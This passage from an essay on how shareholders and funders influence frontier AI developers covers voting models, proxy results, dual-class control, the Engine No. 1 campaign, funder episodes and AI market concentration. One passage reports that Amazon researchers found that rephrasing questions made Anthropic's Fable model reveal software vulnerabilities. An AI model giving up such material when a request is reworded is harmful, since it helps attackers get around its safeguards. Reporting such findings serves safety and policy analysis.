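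For a shareholder with a tiny stake, the right-hand side is almost zero, so anyone in that position who cares about others even slightly will vote to stop the pollution whenever *h* exceeds *d*. If most shareholders are like this, a majority vote gives the best result for society.

Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 DuPont could have burned a toxic waste product for $19 million, but it released the waste into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. By the formula, the family would have favoured incineration only if they valued a dollar to other people at more than about 1.1 cents. Incineration would have cost a person with $500,000 spread across the American stock market 19 cents. The economists stress that they have no evidence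 that the family took part in the decision.

The model therefore implies that big shareholders have more reason to vote against preventing harm to others, because they bear more of the cost. This conflicts with a common view in finance that big shareholders make companies better run. Technology founders with most of their wealth in one company are in the same position as the Bronfmans. Anthropic's founders would lose less from a costly safeguard because they have pledged to donate most of their shares.

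Selling works less well than voting in the model because selfish investors buy some of the unwanted shares, so if 10% of investors divest, fewer than 10% of companies become clean. But selling works better when most investors are completely selfish, since they would vote down any proposal.

*Exit vs. Voice*, by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, makes a case for voting that depends on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI developers. Its model assumes a binding vote, but proposals under Rule 14a-8 are usually advisory. It assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, but investors disagree widely about the danger of AI. It also assumes that no one has a controlling block of votes. In a plain-language summary, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales give Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority at Facebook, now Meta, as a case where this kind of pressure can't work.

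The model also assumes that a company that cleans up keeps producing as much as before, so it loses no business to dirtier competitors. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of harm. A diversified shareholder who cares at all about other people should vote for it. But if customers move to a careless rival and this wipes out 80% of the benefit, the safeguard prevents only $600 million of harm, and the same shareholder should vote against it.

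Shareholders could address this by voting for the safeguard at every developer at once. Large index funds could do so because they own shares in most listed technology companies. Broccardo and colleagues find that their result still holds when shareholders vote on all their companies together, because the costs and benefits grow in proportion. But they warn that people may mind a loss across their whole portfolio more than the sum of many small ones, so a fund voting on their behalf might be too cautious about paying for safety.

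### What shareholders have asked about AI

The table gives a selection of AI proposals at five large technology companies. The fourth column estimates support after removing insiders' votes.

| Company and date | Request | In favour | In favour among outside votes | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 21% | About 21% | Opposed it; published a general report on responsible AI in May 2024, as already promised |
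| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% | About 38% | Opposed it; published AI principles that June alongside new products |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sourcing of AI training data | About 36% | About 36% | Opposed it, citing existing safeguards |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | About 22% | Opposed it |
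| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | Under 25% | Under 25% | Opposed it |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Climate and AI energy report again | 18.4% | About 20% | Opposed it, citing existing disclosures |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | At least 26% | Opposed it |
| Meta, May 2026 | Climate and AI energy report | 6.9% | At least 18% | Opposed it, citing existing disclosures |
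| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 38% | Opposed it, citing existing controls |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 29% | Opposed it, citing its AI principles |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 12% | Opposed it; had set up a risk committee in October 2025 |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI's water use | 1.5% | 5% | Opposed it, citing existing reports |

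Insiders own very little of Microsoft or Apple, so excluding their votes barely changes the result. The Alphabet estimates assume that every share in the insiders' special class voted with the board. If some didn't, support among the other shareholders was lower than estimated. The Meta figures assume that Zuckerberg voted against each proposal and that every other shareholder voted. Some outside shareholders always fail to vote, so these figures are minimums.

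Most of these proposals are requests for a report on a more immediate problem, such as misinformation, data or energy. None is a request for a company to slow down, limit a model's capabilities or let outsiders test for catastrophic risks. Glass Lewis calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Weaker proposals reaching the ballot may explain part of the fall, since support for the data report at Alphabet hardly changed.

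Shareholder proposals of all kinds are also faring badly. Investors submitted about 789 in 2026, down from 951 the year before, and only about 7% of those that went to a vote won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). GeekWire reports that two human rights proposals at Microsoft in December 2025 won more than a quarter of the vote, far more than the AI proposals on the same ballot. The human rights proposals followed protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. Microsoft's next shareholder meeting is on 8 December 2026.

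It is hard to find a case where a vote changed what a company did. The closest is Alphabet's risk committee, where the proposal had some influence, according to the vendor's analysis. But Alphabet created the committee eight months before the vote and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. Shareholders' requests can still lead to concessions in private talks before any vote.

The newest proposals, filed on 30 November 2026 by SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, ask Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report what their AI spending earns. The group acknowledges on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that AI may pose existential risks, but its proposals request figures for AI revenue and the revenue needed to earn a competitive return. If the figures are disappointing, investors may press the companies to build less, or they may equally press them to sell more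 and sooner.

### Who can outvote whom

Multi-class shares give some holders, usually founders, a larger share of the votes than of the equity. Alphabet has three classes: Class A carries one vote per share, Class B carries ten and Class C carries none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares but 58.9% of the votes, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta but owns less than a fifth of the company. At SpaceX, which develops AI through its SpaceXAI division, Elon Musk has significant voting power through a similar structure, according to Webull.

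Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the five classes:

- Class A is what the public buys. It carries one vote per share, but all Class A holders together never have more than 49.9%.
- Class F is a single share that the seven founders hold through a joint company. It always carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and they would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their other shares.
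- Class T is also a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of the board.
- Class N carries no votes unless the law requires them. Its main holders are business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class E belongs to employees and carries votes only on certain limited matters.

The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, at least a tenth of that class. Outside shareholders therefore have at most about 45% of the general votes. The next table shows what would happen if they all backed the same safety proposal.

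| Company | Who has control | Most that outsiders can muster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders on general votes; trust over most board seats | About 45% | Fails unless the founders agree to it or deadlock |
| OpenAI | Non-profit foundation, which appoints the board | No vote on directors | No public ballot to put it on |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | About 41% | Fails if the holders of Class B oppose it |
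| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 39% | Fails if Zuckerberg opposes it |
| SpaceX | Musk, through shares with extra votes | Whatever Musk's shares leave | Fails if Musk opposes it and holds a majority |
| Amazon | No one; Jeff Bezos has just under a tenth | About 91% | Passes, as advice |
| Microsoft and Apple | No one | Nearly 100% | Passes, as advice |

The deadlock rule at Anthropic gives outsiders a small chance to influence votes. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. With three founders in favour, three against and one abstaining, the public shareholders would decide. The share also disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

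Even a successful proposal would only advise Anthropic's board. The trustees have more direct power because they can replace most of the directors, but public shareholders don't choose the trustees. The four trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. So Anthropic's staff may have more formal power over the company than the funds that own far more of it.

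OpenAI is not yet a listed company. Its foundation appoints the directors and can remove them. An October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware requires the directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety and security. Investors who want OpenAI to be more careful would do better to approach the foundation or the attorneys general than to campaign for votes. That protection may not last. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if the agreement hindered a stock market listing.

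In 2026, a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% of the vote overall and an estimated 96% outside Class B. But equal votes would not have passed any of that year's AI proposals, the most popular of which had only 38% support among those same shareholders. For now, ordinary investors' lack of interest is as much of an obstacle as the founders' control. A founder who worries more than investors do could use that control to keep a costly safeguard that they opposed.

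Outside shareholders could win a shareholder vote at Amazon or Microsoft, which supply and partly own frontier AI developers. A majority at either company could ask its board to attach safety conditions to its cloud contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would not help, because they carry no general voting rights.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best precedent for investors changing a powerful company is the campaign by a tiny investment fund, Engine No. 1, against the oil company ExxonMobil. In late 2020 the fund, which owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares, nominated four candidates for the company's board. In May 2021, shareholders elected three of them to the 12-member board, despite the company's opposition.

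Exxon had no founder with extra votes, so persuading the large funds was enough. The big pension funds of California and New York backed the campaign, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage index funds for millions of savers, each voted for some of the candidates. Engine No. 1 also had a strong financial case, which could appeal to investors with no interest in the climate. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, and Engine No. 1 argued that the company had spent too much on poor projects, had few directors with energy experience and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil.

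In January 2022, Exxon set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal leaves out the much larger emissions from customers burning its products. Oil prices soon recovered, and in 2023 Exxon agreed to buy a major shale producer, Pioneer Natural Resources, for about $60 billion. Exxon's output rose from the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024. For several years the company expanded its plans for low-carbon investment, but in December 2025 it cut them by a third, to $20 billion.

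Exxon also became more aggressive towards other investors. In January 2024 it sued two of them, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep a climate proposal off its ballot. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon pursued the case until Arjuna promised not to submit a similar one. In 2025 the company introduced a scheme that lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board.

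The new directors may have made Exxon spend more carefully, and no one knows how much oil it would have produced without them. But with only three of the 12 seats, they did not turn the company away from oil, and most shareholders had little reason to want that once oil was profitable again. A similar campaign at Microsoft or Amazon could probably win seats if AI spending started to lose money. Directors elected on that argument would have a mandate to cut wasteful data centres, but not to delay a profitable model because it was dangerous. Engine No. 1 itself joined the AI boom in January 2025, when it announced a venture with Chevron, Exxon's largest American rival, to build gas-fired power plants for data centres.

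## What funders have asked of AI companies in private

Shareholders who can't win a vote may still persuade a company's managers in private. Anthropic's managers, for example, have good reason to listen to Amazon and Google. The two companies together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, in shares that generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, adds that they supply Anthropic's computing power and sell AI of their own.

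A funder without a vote can still have informal influence over a developer, because the developer needs further investment, chips or cloud services that the funder could withhold. The funder doesn't have to threaten to withhold them. A developer that expects to raise money next year, for example, may drop a plan its backers would dislike before anyone objects.

The funder can be just as dependent on the AI company. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, and Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon could hurt Anthropic badly by cutting it off, but would also damage its own profits and chip business.

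### How much power investors have

*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a research proposal from a 2024 training programme in AI safety, suggests that investors' power varies by company, type of decision and timescale. It questions the common view that investors are to blame for the race between AI developers because they would punish executives for slowing down, even though the executives know the risks. Companies that neglect profit do tend to go bankrupt or never find funding, but only on average and over long periods. Investors regularly fail to stop companies from making ruinous decisions, as happened at the crypto exchange FTX.

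Alphabet is Google DeepMind's only owner and sets its budget. OpenAI must keep persuading outsiders to cover its losses, while Anthropic has enough cash to ignore investors for a while. Investors quickly notice a lost contract or a late product, but they may never hear that a developer cut short a safety test, so their influence is probably strongest over commercial decisions. A developer can train and release a model before its backers understand what it has done, though it can't defy them for years if it needs their money.

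If investors force developers to race, convincing investors of the danger could slow the race. If executives are already free of investors' control, persuading investors would achieve little, and the executives' own judgement would matter much more. OpenAI has told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", which suggests its executives have some freedom from investors. One reply in the discussion of the proposal objects that such a disclaimer would count for little in court unless the company's structure backed it up.

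Four episodes offer some evidence on whether funders want safety at all.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit research lab, so the money bought no shares, but the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said publicly that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money, and that it hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

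This is the clearest case of a funder that wanted safety. It had leverage at first, since its $10 million a year was about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. The leverage didn't last, because in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times the whole grant. OpenAI went on to train GPT-3 and sell access to it while Karnofsky was still a director.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the same year and was one of the four directors who later voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The foundation's influence may therefore have continued after its funding ended, though Toner made her own decisions and didn't represent the foundation.

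Nobody outside the boardroom knows what Karnofsky asked for or what OpenAI would have done without him. The grant may have made OpenAI more cautious, or it may mainly have helped a future frontier developer through its early years. Karnofsky also had personal ties to two OpenAI researchers, who might have listened to him without the grant. The foundation disclosed at the time that both researchers advised it and shared a house with him, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them.

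### Microsoft and the staff in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it in cloud services, but had no seat on the board. It learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Two days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Their letter said Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs. By 21 November, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a largely new board. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in 2024.

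The employees could halt OpenAI's research by leaving, and Microsoft could give them somewhere to go together, with computing power and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. Without that offer, the staff could still have joined other companies or a new venture of Altman's, but they would probably have scattered, and a new company would have needed time to obtain chips. Microsoft could have withheld money and cloud services on its own, but its products ran on OpenAI's models.

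A commenter on the investor-power proposal tentatively concludes that Microsoft's power came from its credible threat to hire everyone away, and that talent may matter more than capital. The order of events fits this, since Nadella's offer came before the letter. But many employees had publicly supported Altman over the weekend, and they stood to lose money if the company fell apart, because an investment firm was about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

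The episode shows that a funder without a vote can help reverse a decision by a board designed to be independent of investors, though it isn't evidence that Microsoft was against safety. A law firm's review for the new board found in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Microsoft was protecting a supplier that seemed about to collapse, and even on Toner's account, nobody asked it to choose between a safer OpenAI and a faster one.

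### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which he said would require every government contractor to stop using its models in any part of their business.

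The contract in dispute was reportedly worth about $200 million, or 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The label was a much bigger threat, because most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* describes how investors responded. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors also contacted people they knew in the administration. The investors wanted a settlement that would avoid a ban across all Pentagon contractors. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

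Other investors took Anthropic's side. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six people who had invested in the company. Alberto Emprin, who runs 3LB Seed Capital, publicly praised Amodei's stance. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two limits but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. But Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position.

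*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when it came up in a meeting with Hegseth. But an industry group that includes Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI sent Hegseth a letter of concern, which didn't mention Anthropic by name.

Anthropic kept both limits, and the Pentagon applied the label. In the lawsuit that followed, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

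Some investors told Reuters that if Amodei appeared to give in, he would alienate a core group of employees and the many consumers who had turned to Anthropic because of his stance. Its chatbot had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Investors who wanted a quieter approach were therefore competing with employees and consumers, whom Anthropic also needed.

Most of these investors seem to have been asking for better diplomacy, which Anthropic could have tried without giving up either restriction, so their requests don't show that they opposed the limits. The case also doesn't prove that investors are weak, because Amodei turned down a request, not an ultimatum. There is no report that anyone threatened to withhold money, and Anthropic had just raised $30 billion.

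The limits' effect on how the military uses AI is uncertain. OpenAI took over the classified work within hours of Trump's order, and Altman said its agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon gained little by switching, but outsiders can't compare the two contracts' terms.

A few months later, Amazon did act on a possible danger, but it went to the White House rather than pressing Anthropic in private. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon's researchers tested Anthropic's Fable model after its release and found that rephrasing a question could make it reveal software vulnerabilities. Export controls on the model followed after Amazon shared the finding. Amazon's staff may have been alarmed, but the company also sells competing AI, so the case is weak evidence that a large investor will put safety ahead of its financial stake.

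### Calling for a slowdown while raising money

In the week of 7 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". That Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman agreed that developers should slow down and announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Chatbot subscribers soon sued over these statements, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors.

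*Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI. Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), he said he would have no problem standing up to investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop development.

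Safety may not have been the main reason for OpenAI's delay in going public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) notes that the *New York Times* had reported in June that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. A major consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and quickly tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September. Garfinkle wonders whether executives find it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns.

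Postponing a share sale also doesn't slow research. OpenAI went on seeking private money that autumn. A company that stays private depends on fewer, larger backers who can speak to its chief executive directly. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that listing would make Anthropic less reliant on single giants such as Google and Amazon for money, though Anthropic still needs their chips.

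Anthropic had been issuing warnings while raising money for months. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other AI companies agreed and someone could enforce it. It was also signing enormous computing contracts at the time. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If a company sells shares on such a plan and later decides to slow down, its new owners have grounds for complaint.

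AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) cites investors' worry that an industry-wide slowdown would hurt many companies. The analyst Gil Luria thought the calls for a slowdown should not concern investors much, because neither company was offering to stop training models or to stop using more computing power. *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that some customers were uneasy too.

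By 19 November, any nervousness about Anthropic had passed. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed 17% above it. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that American share indexes had hit seven-month lows. Buyers may have believed in a slowdown and thought Anthropic would prosper anyway, or they may have agreed with Luria that it wasn't serious. The share price is consistent with either view. There is no public record of any investor asking either company to slow down or to drop the idea, so this case reveals more about what executives felt free to say than about what funders wanted.

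### Should investors with broad portfolios fear a catastrophe?

A large pension fund owns small stakes in companies across the economy, including those an AI disaster would damage. It should therefore want AI developers to be careful even when carelessness is profitable for the developers. Persuading a developer to take precautions might protect the fund, unlike selling the fund's shares in that developer.

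Suppose a fund owns 1% of every company in the world. By rushing, one AI developer can increase its own value by $200 billion, of which the fund receives $2 billion. Rushing also adds some probability *p* of a disaster that destroys a fifth of the other companies' combined value of $100 trillion. The fund's share of that loss would be $200 billion, so it should oppose the rush if

*p* × $200 billion > $2 billion

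that is, if *p* is more than 1%. An investor who owned only the developer would ignore the damage to other companies and would accept a much higher risk. Nor could the fund count on insurance, since Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the whole industry's capacity.

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His figure covers AI as a whole, while *p* is only the risk added by one company's haste, so believing his estimate does not by itself give a fund an overwhelming case for intervening.

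The fund also profits from AI elsewhere. If rushing raised the value of chipmakers, cloud companies and AI's business users by $2 trillion, the fund would gain a total of $22 billion, and it would object only if the added risk exceeded about 11%. The threshold also rises if rivals carry on regardless. For example, it rises from the original 1% to 5% if holding back one developer removes only a fifth of the added danger. The fund would lose less if customers moved to those rivals, because it owns shares in them too.

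So far, few of the investors close to frontier developers have been broad owners of this kind. Venture capital firms rely on a few very large successes to pay for many failures, and they can lose no more than they invest in a company. Amazon and Google have large businesses to protect, but those businesses sell AI. Funds that hold only listed shares couldn't buy Anthropic until November, and they still can't buy OpenAI. Those funds could already have pressed Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but most outside shareholders in those companies rejected even requests for reports.

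Fund managers also have little incentive to act on their savers' behalf. A campaign against reckless development would help competing funds that had paid nothing for it. Savers compare funds by their fees and recent returns, neither of which would show that a fund had helped prevent a catastrophe.

An investor with shares in many companies might also object to uses of AI that safety advocates would not call catastrophic. One question in the investor-power proposal is whether developers would hold back from automating industries in which their investors own other companies. Such restraint could slow the spread of AI products without making the models less dangerous.

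### Only the conflicts that leak

Private pressure usually becomes public when something goes wrong. If a funder asks for an extra safety test and gets it, neither the funder nor the developer has a reason to call a journalist. Suppose that funders make 100 such requests and developers grant 90 of them. If 1% of the granted requests leak but 30% of the refused ones do, outsiders will hear of about four cases, three of them refusals. They would conclude that funders are powerless, even though developers had granted nearly all the requests.

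The same distortion can hide pressure against safety. A developer that shortens its testing to please a backer has even more reason to keep the conversation private. An executive who knows how investors would react may also never propose a slower plan, leaving no record of the pressure.

Funders who talk to reporters have their own purposes, and others may be silent because they were asked to be. During the Pentagon dispute, one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence, while another feared that speaking up would anger the administration further. Journalists who counted only public supporters would therefore have underestimated Anthropic's backing.

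Contracts are a better guide than leaks to what funders ask for, because a company going public has to publish its important agreements even if there has been no dispute. Anthropic's agreements included Google's revenue targets. Those terms could well be typical of what large funders ask for when they have the power to insist, but they come from only one developer. OpenAI's agreements with its backers will stay mostly private until it goes public.

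## Does a more concentrated AI market make development riskier?

Anti-monopoly campaigners want to reduce the power of the companies that fund and supply AI developers, rather than ask those companies for better terms. But competition tends to make firms produce more, charge less and hurry, so it could make AI development riskier.

### Four things people call monopoly

Some of the disagreement arises because campaigners use "concentration" for at least four conditions. Concentration itself is how much of a market's sales or supply a few firms account for. Market power is a firm's ability to profitably keep its price above the competitive level. Ownership ties are the stakes that suppliers hold in the developers they supply. Political power is the ability to shape the laws that would restrain a firm. A market can have one of these without the others. For example, the only two supermarkets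 in a small town may compete so hard on price that neither has any market power.

Political power belongs to companies rather than markets, but the other three vary by layer of the industry.

| Layer | Concentration | Market power | Ownership ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, though large buyers now design their own | Strong | Nvidia invests in its customers |
| Cloud | High | Uncertain | Amazon, Google and Microsoft own parts of developers |
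| Models | High at the frontier, low just behind it | Weak so far | Suppliers are also shareholders |
| Applications | Lower | Little sign yet | Some developers sell their own |

Market power is easiest to see in chips. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so its products cost it about a quarter of what it charged for them. Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar as operating profit even after paying for research and other running costs, so those costs don't explain the high margin. Some customers are avoiding these prices by designing their own chips. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it had designed itself, according to Epoch AI.

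Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Together with Meta and Oracle, they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration doesn't show that the companies can overcharge. Amazon's share of cloud spending fell by two points in a year while Google's rose by two.

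Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three companies at the frontier of general-purpose models, "maybe three and a half". Yet the lead has changed hands repeatedly and prices have fallen. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model, then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August. Several companies also compete in applications. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes OpenAI as the most visible leader among consumers and Anthropic as ahead among businesses, while Google and Microsoft benefit from products people already use.

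Ownership ties connect the layers. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia and Amazon invested in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, this means that

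*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

for any way of dividing the output between two firms. Railways are the standard example, because a second line between the same towns costs a fortune and may carry no extra passengers. If frontier AI is similar, a market that regulators break up will tend to become concentrated again.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may well be like this. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company gains users. Those users also supply data that can improve the model and attract more users.

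Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost has to be judged relative to the size of the market. In their example, a business spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving users, and takes in more than $10 billion, so several firms could recover the training cost. Imitation is also cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes its research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's result for about $5 million. They add that developers increasingly train models on practice tasks built by engineers, so user data gives less of an advantage than it did.

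Their sums look small beside Anthropic's $900.9 billion in computing commitments, but much of that computing power will serve customers, and a cost that grows with sales doesn't keep rivals out. A better reason to expect concentration is that leading models now help to build their successors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists this as an advantage of moving first, along with user data and the difficulty of leaving an assistant that has learnt one's habits. If the effect is strong enough, a six-month lead will grow rather than shrink.

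Low-cost imitators matter as much for safety as the leading developers. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. A company that alone led the field could decide when a dangerous capability first appears, but others would soon have it too.

### What a monopolist does to output

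Suppose that chip makers can sell *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q*, and that each unit costs 20 to make. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price falls to 20, and buyers take 80 units. A monopolist has to lower its price on every unit in order to sell one more. Its profit is

(100 − *Q* − 20) × *Q* = 80*Q* − *Q*²

which is highest when *Q* is 40. The monopolist therefore charges 60, earns 1,600 and supplies half as many chips as a competitive market would.

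For markets between these extremes, economists often assume that each seller chooses its output while treating the others' output as fixed. With *n* equal sellers, total output is then 80*n*/(*n* + 1).

| Sellers | Chips supplied | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 53 | 47 |
| 5 | 67 | 33 |
| Very many | 80 | 20 |

In a 1974 lecture, *The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics*, the economist Robert Solow called the monopolist "the conservationist's friend" because a monopolist would use up oil and minerals more slowly than competing firms would. By the same reasoning, a safety advocate who wants slower AI development could favour a chip monopoly, and an antitrust victory over Nvidia would speed AI up.

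The argument works only if the monopolist is restricting supply. If the factories can make just 30 chips, buyers bid the price up to 70 whether one company sells them or ten do. Ending the monopoly would then not increase the number of chips, although the factories might capture some of the profit. Nvidia now seems closer to this case. According to secwatch.observer's summary, its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and a company that wanted to keep chips scarce would have little reason to order so much.

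Nvidia also helps its customers pay. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which suggests about $150 billion for customers. In the example, the monopolist sells nothing to buyers who would pay more than 20 but less than 60. If it can offer them a discount without lowering the price for everyone else, it gains by selling to them too, and output rises towards 80. An investment in a customer that then buys chips resembles such a discount, so a monopolist that finances its buyers slows AI much less than the example suggests.

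In the longer run, as factories expand, Nvidia's prices could start to slow AI development. A developer that spends $10 billion on chips at a 75% margin gets chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. At a 50% margin, the same money would buy twice as many. Google largely avoids paying Nvidia's margin, so cheaper chips would help its rivals most. Ending the chip monopoly might therefore speed up development and add serious competitors.

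A single dominant supplier could also put pressure on AI developers by attaching a safety condition to every sale, without having to coordinate with other suppliers. But Nvidia earns more when its customers build faster, so it has little reason to impose such a condition.

### Competition and the pace of invention

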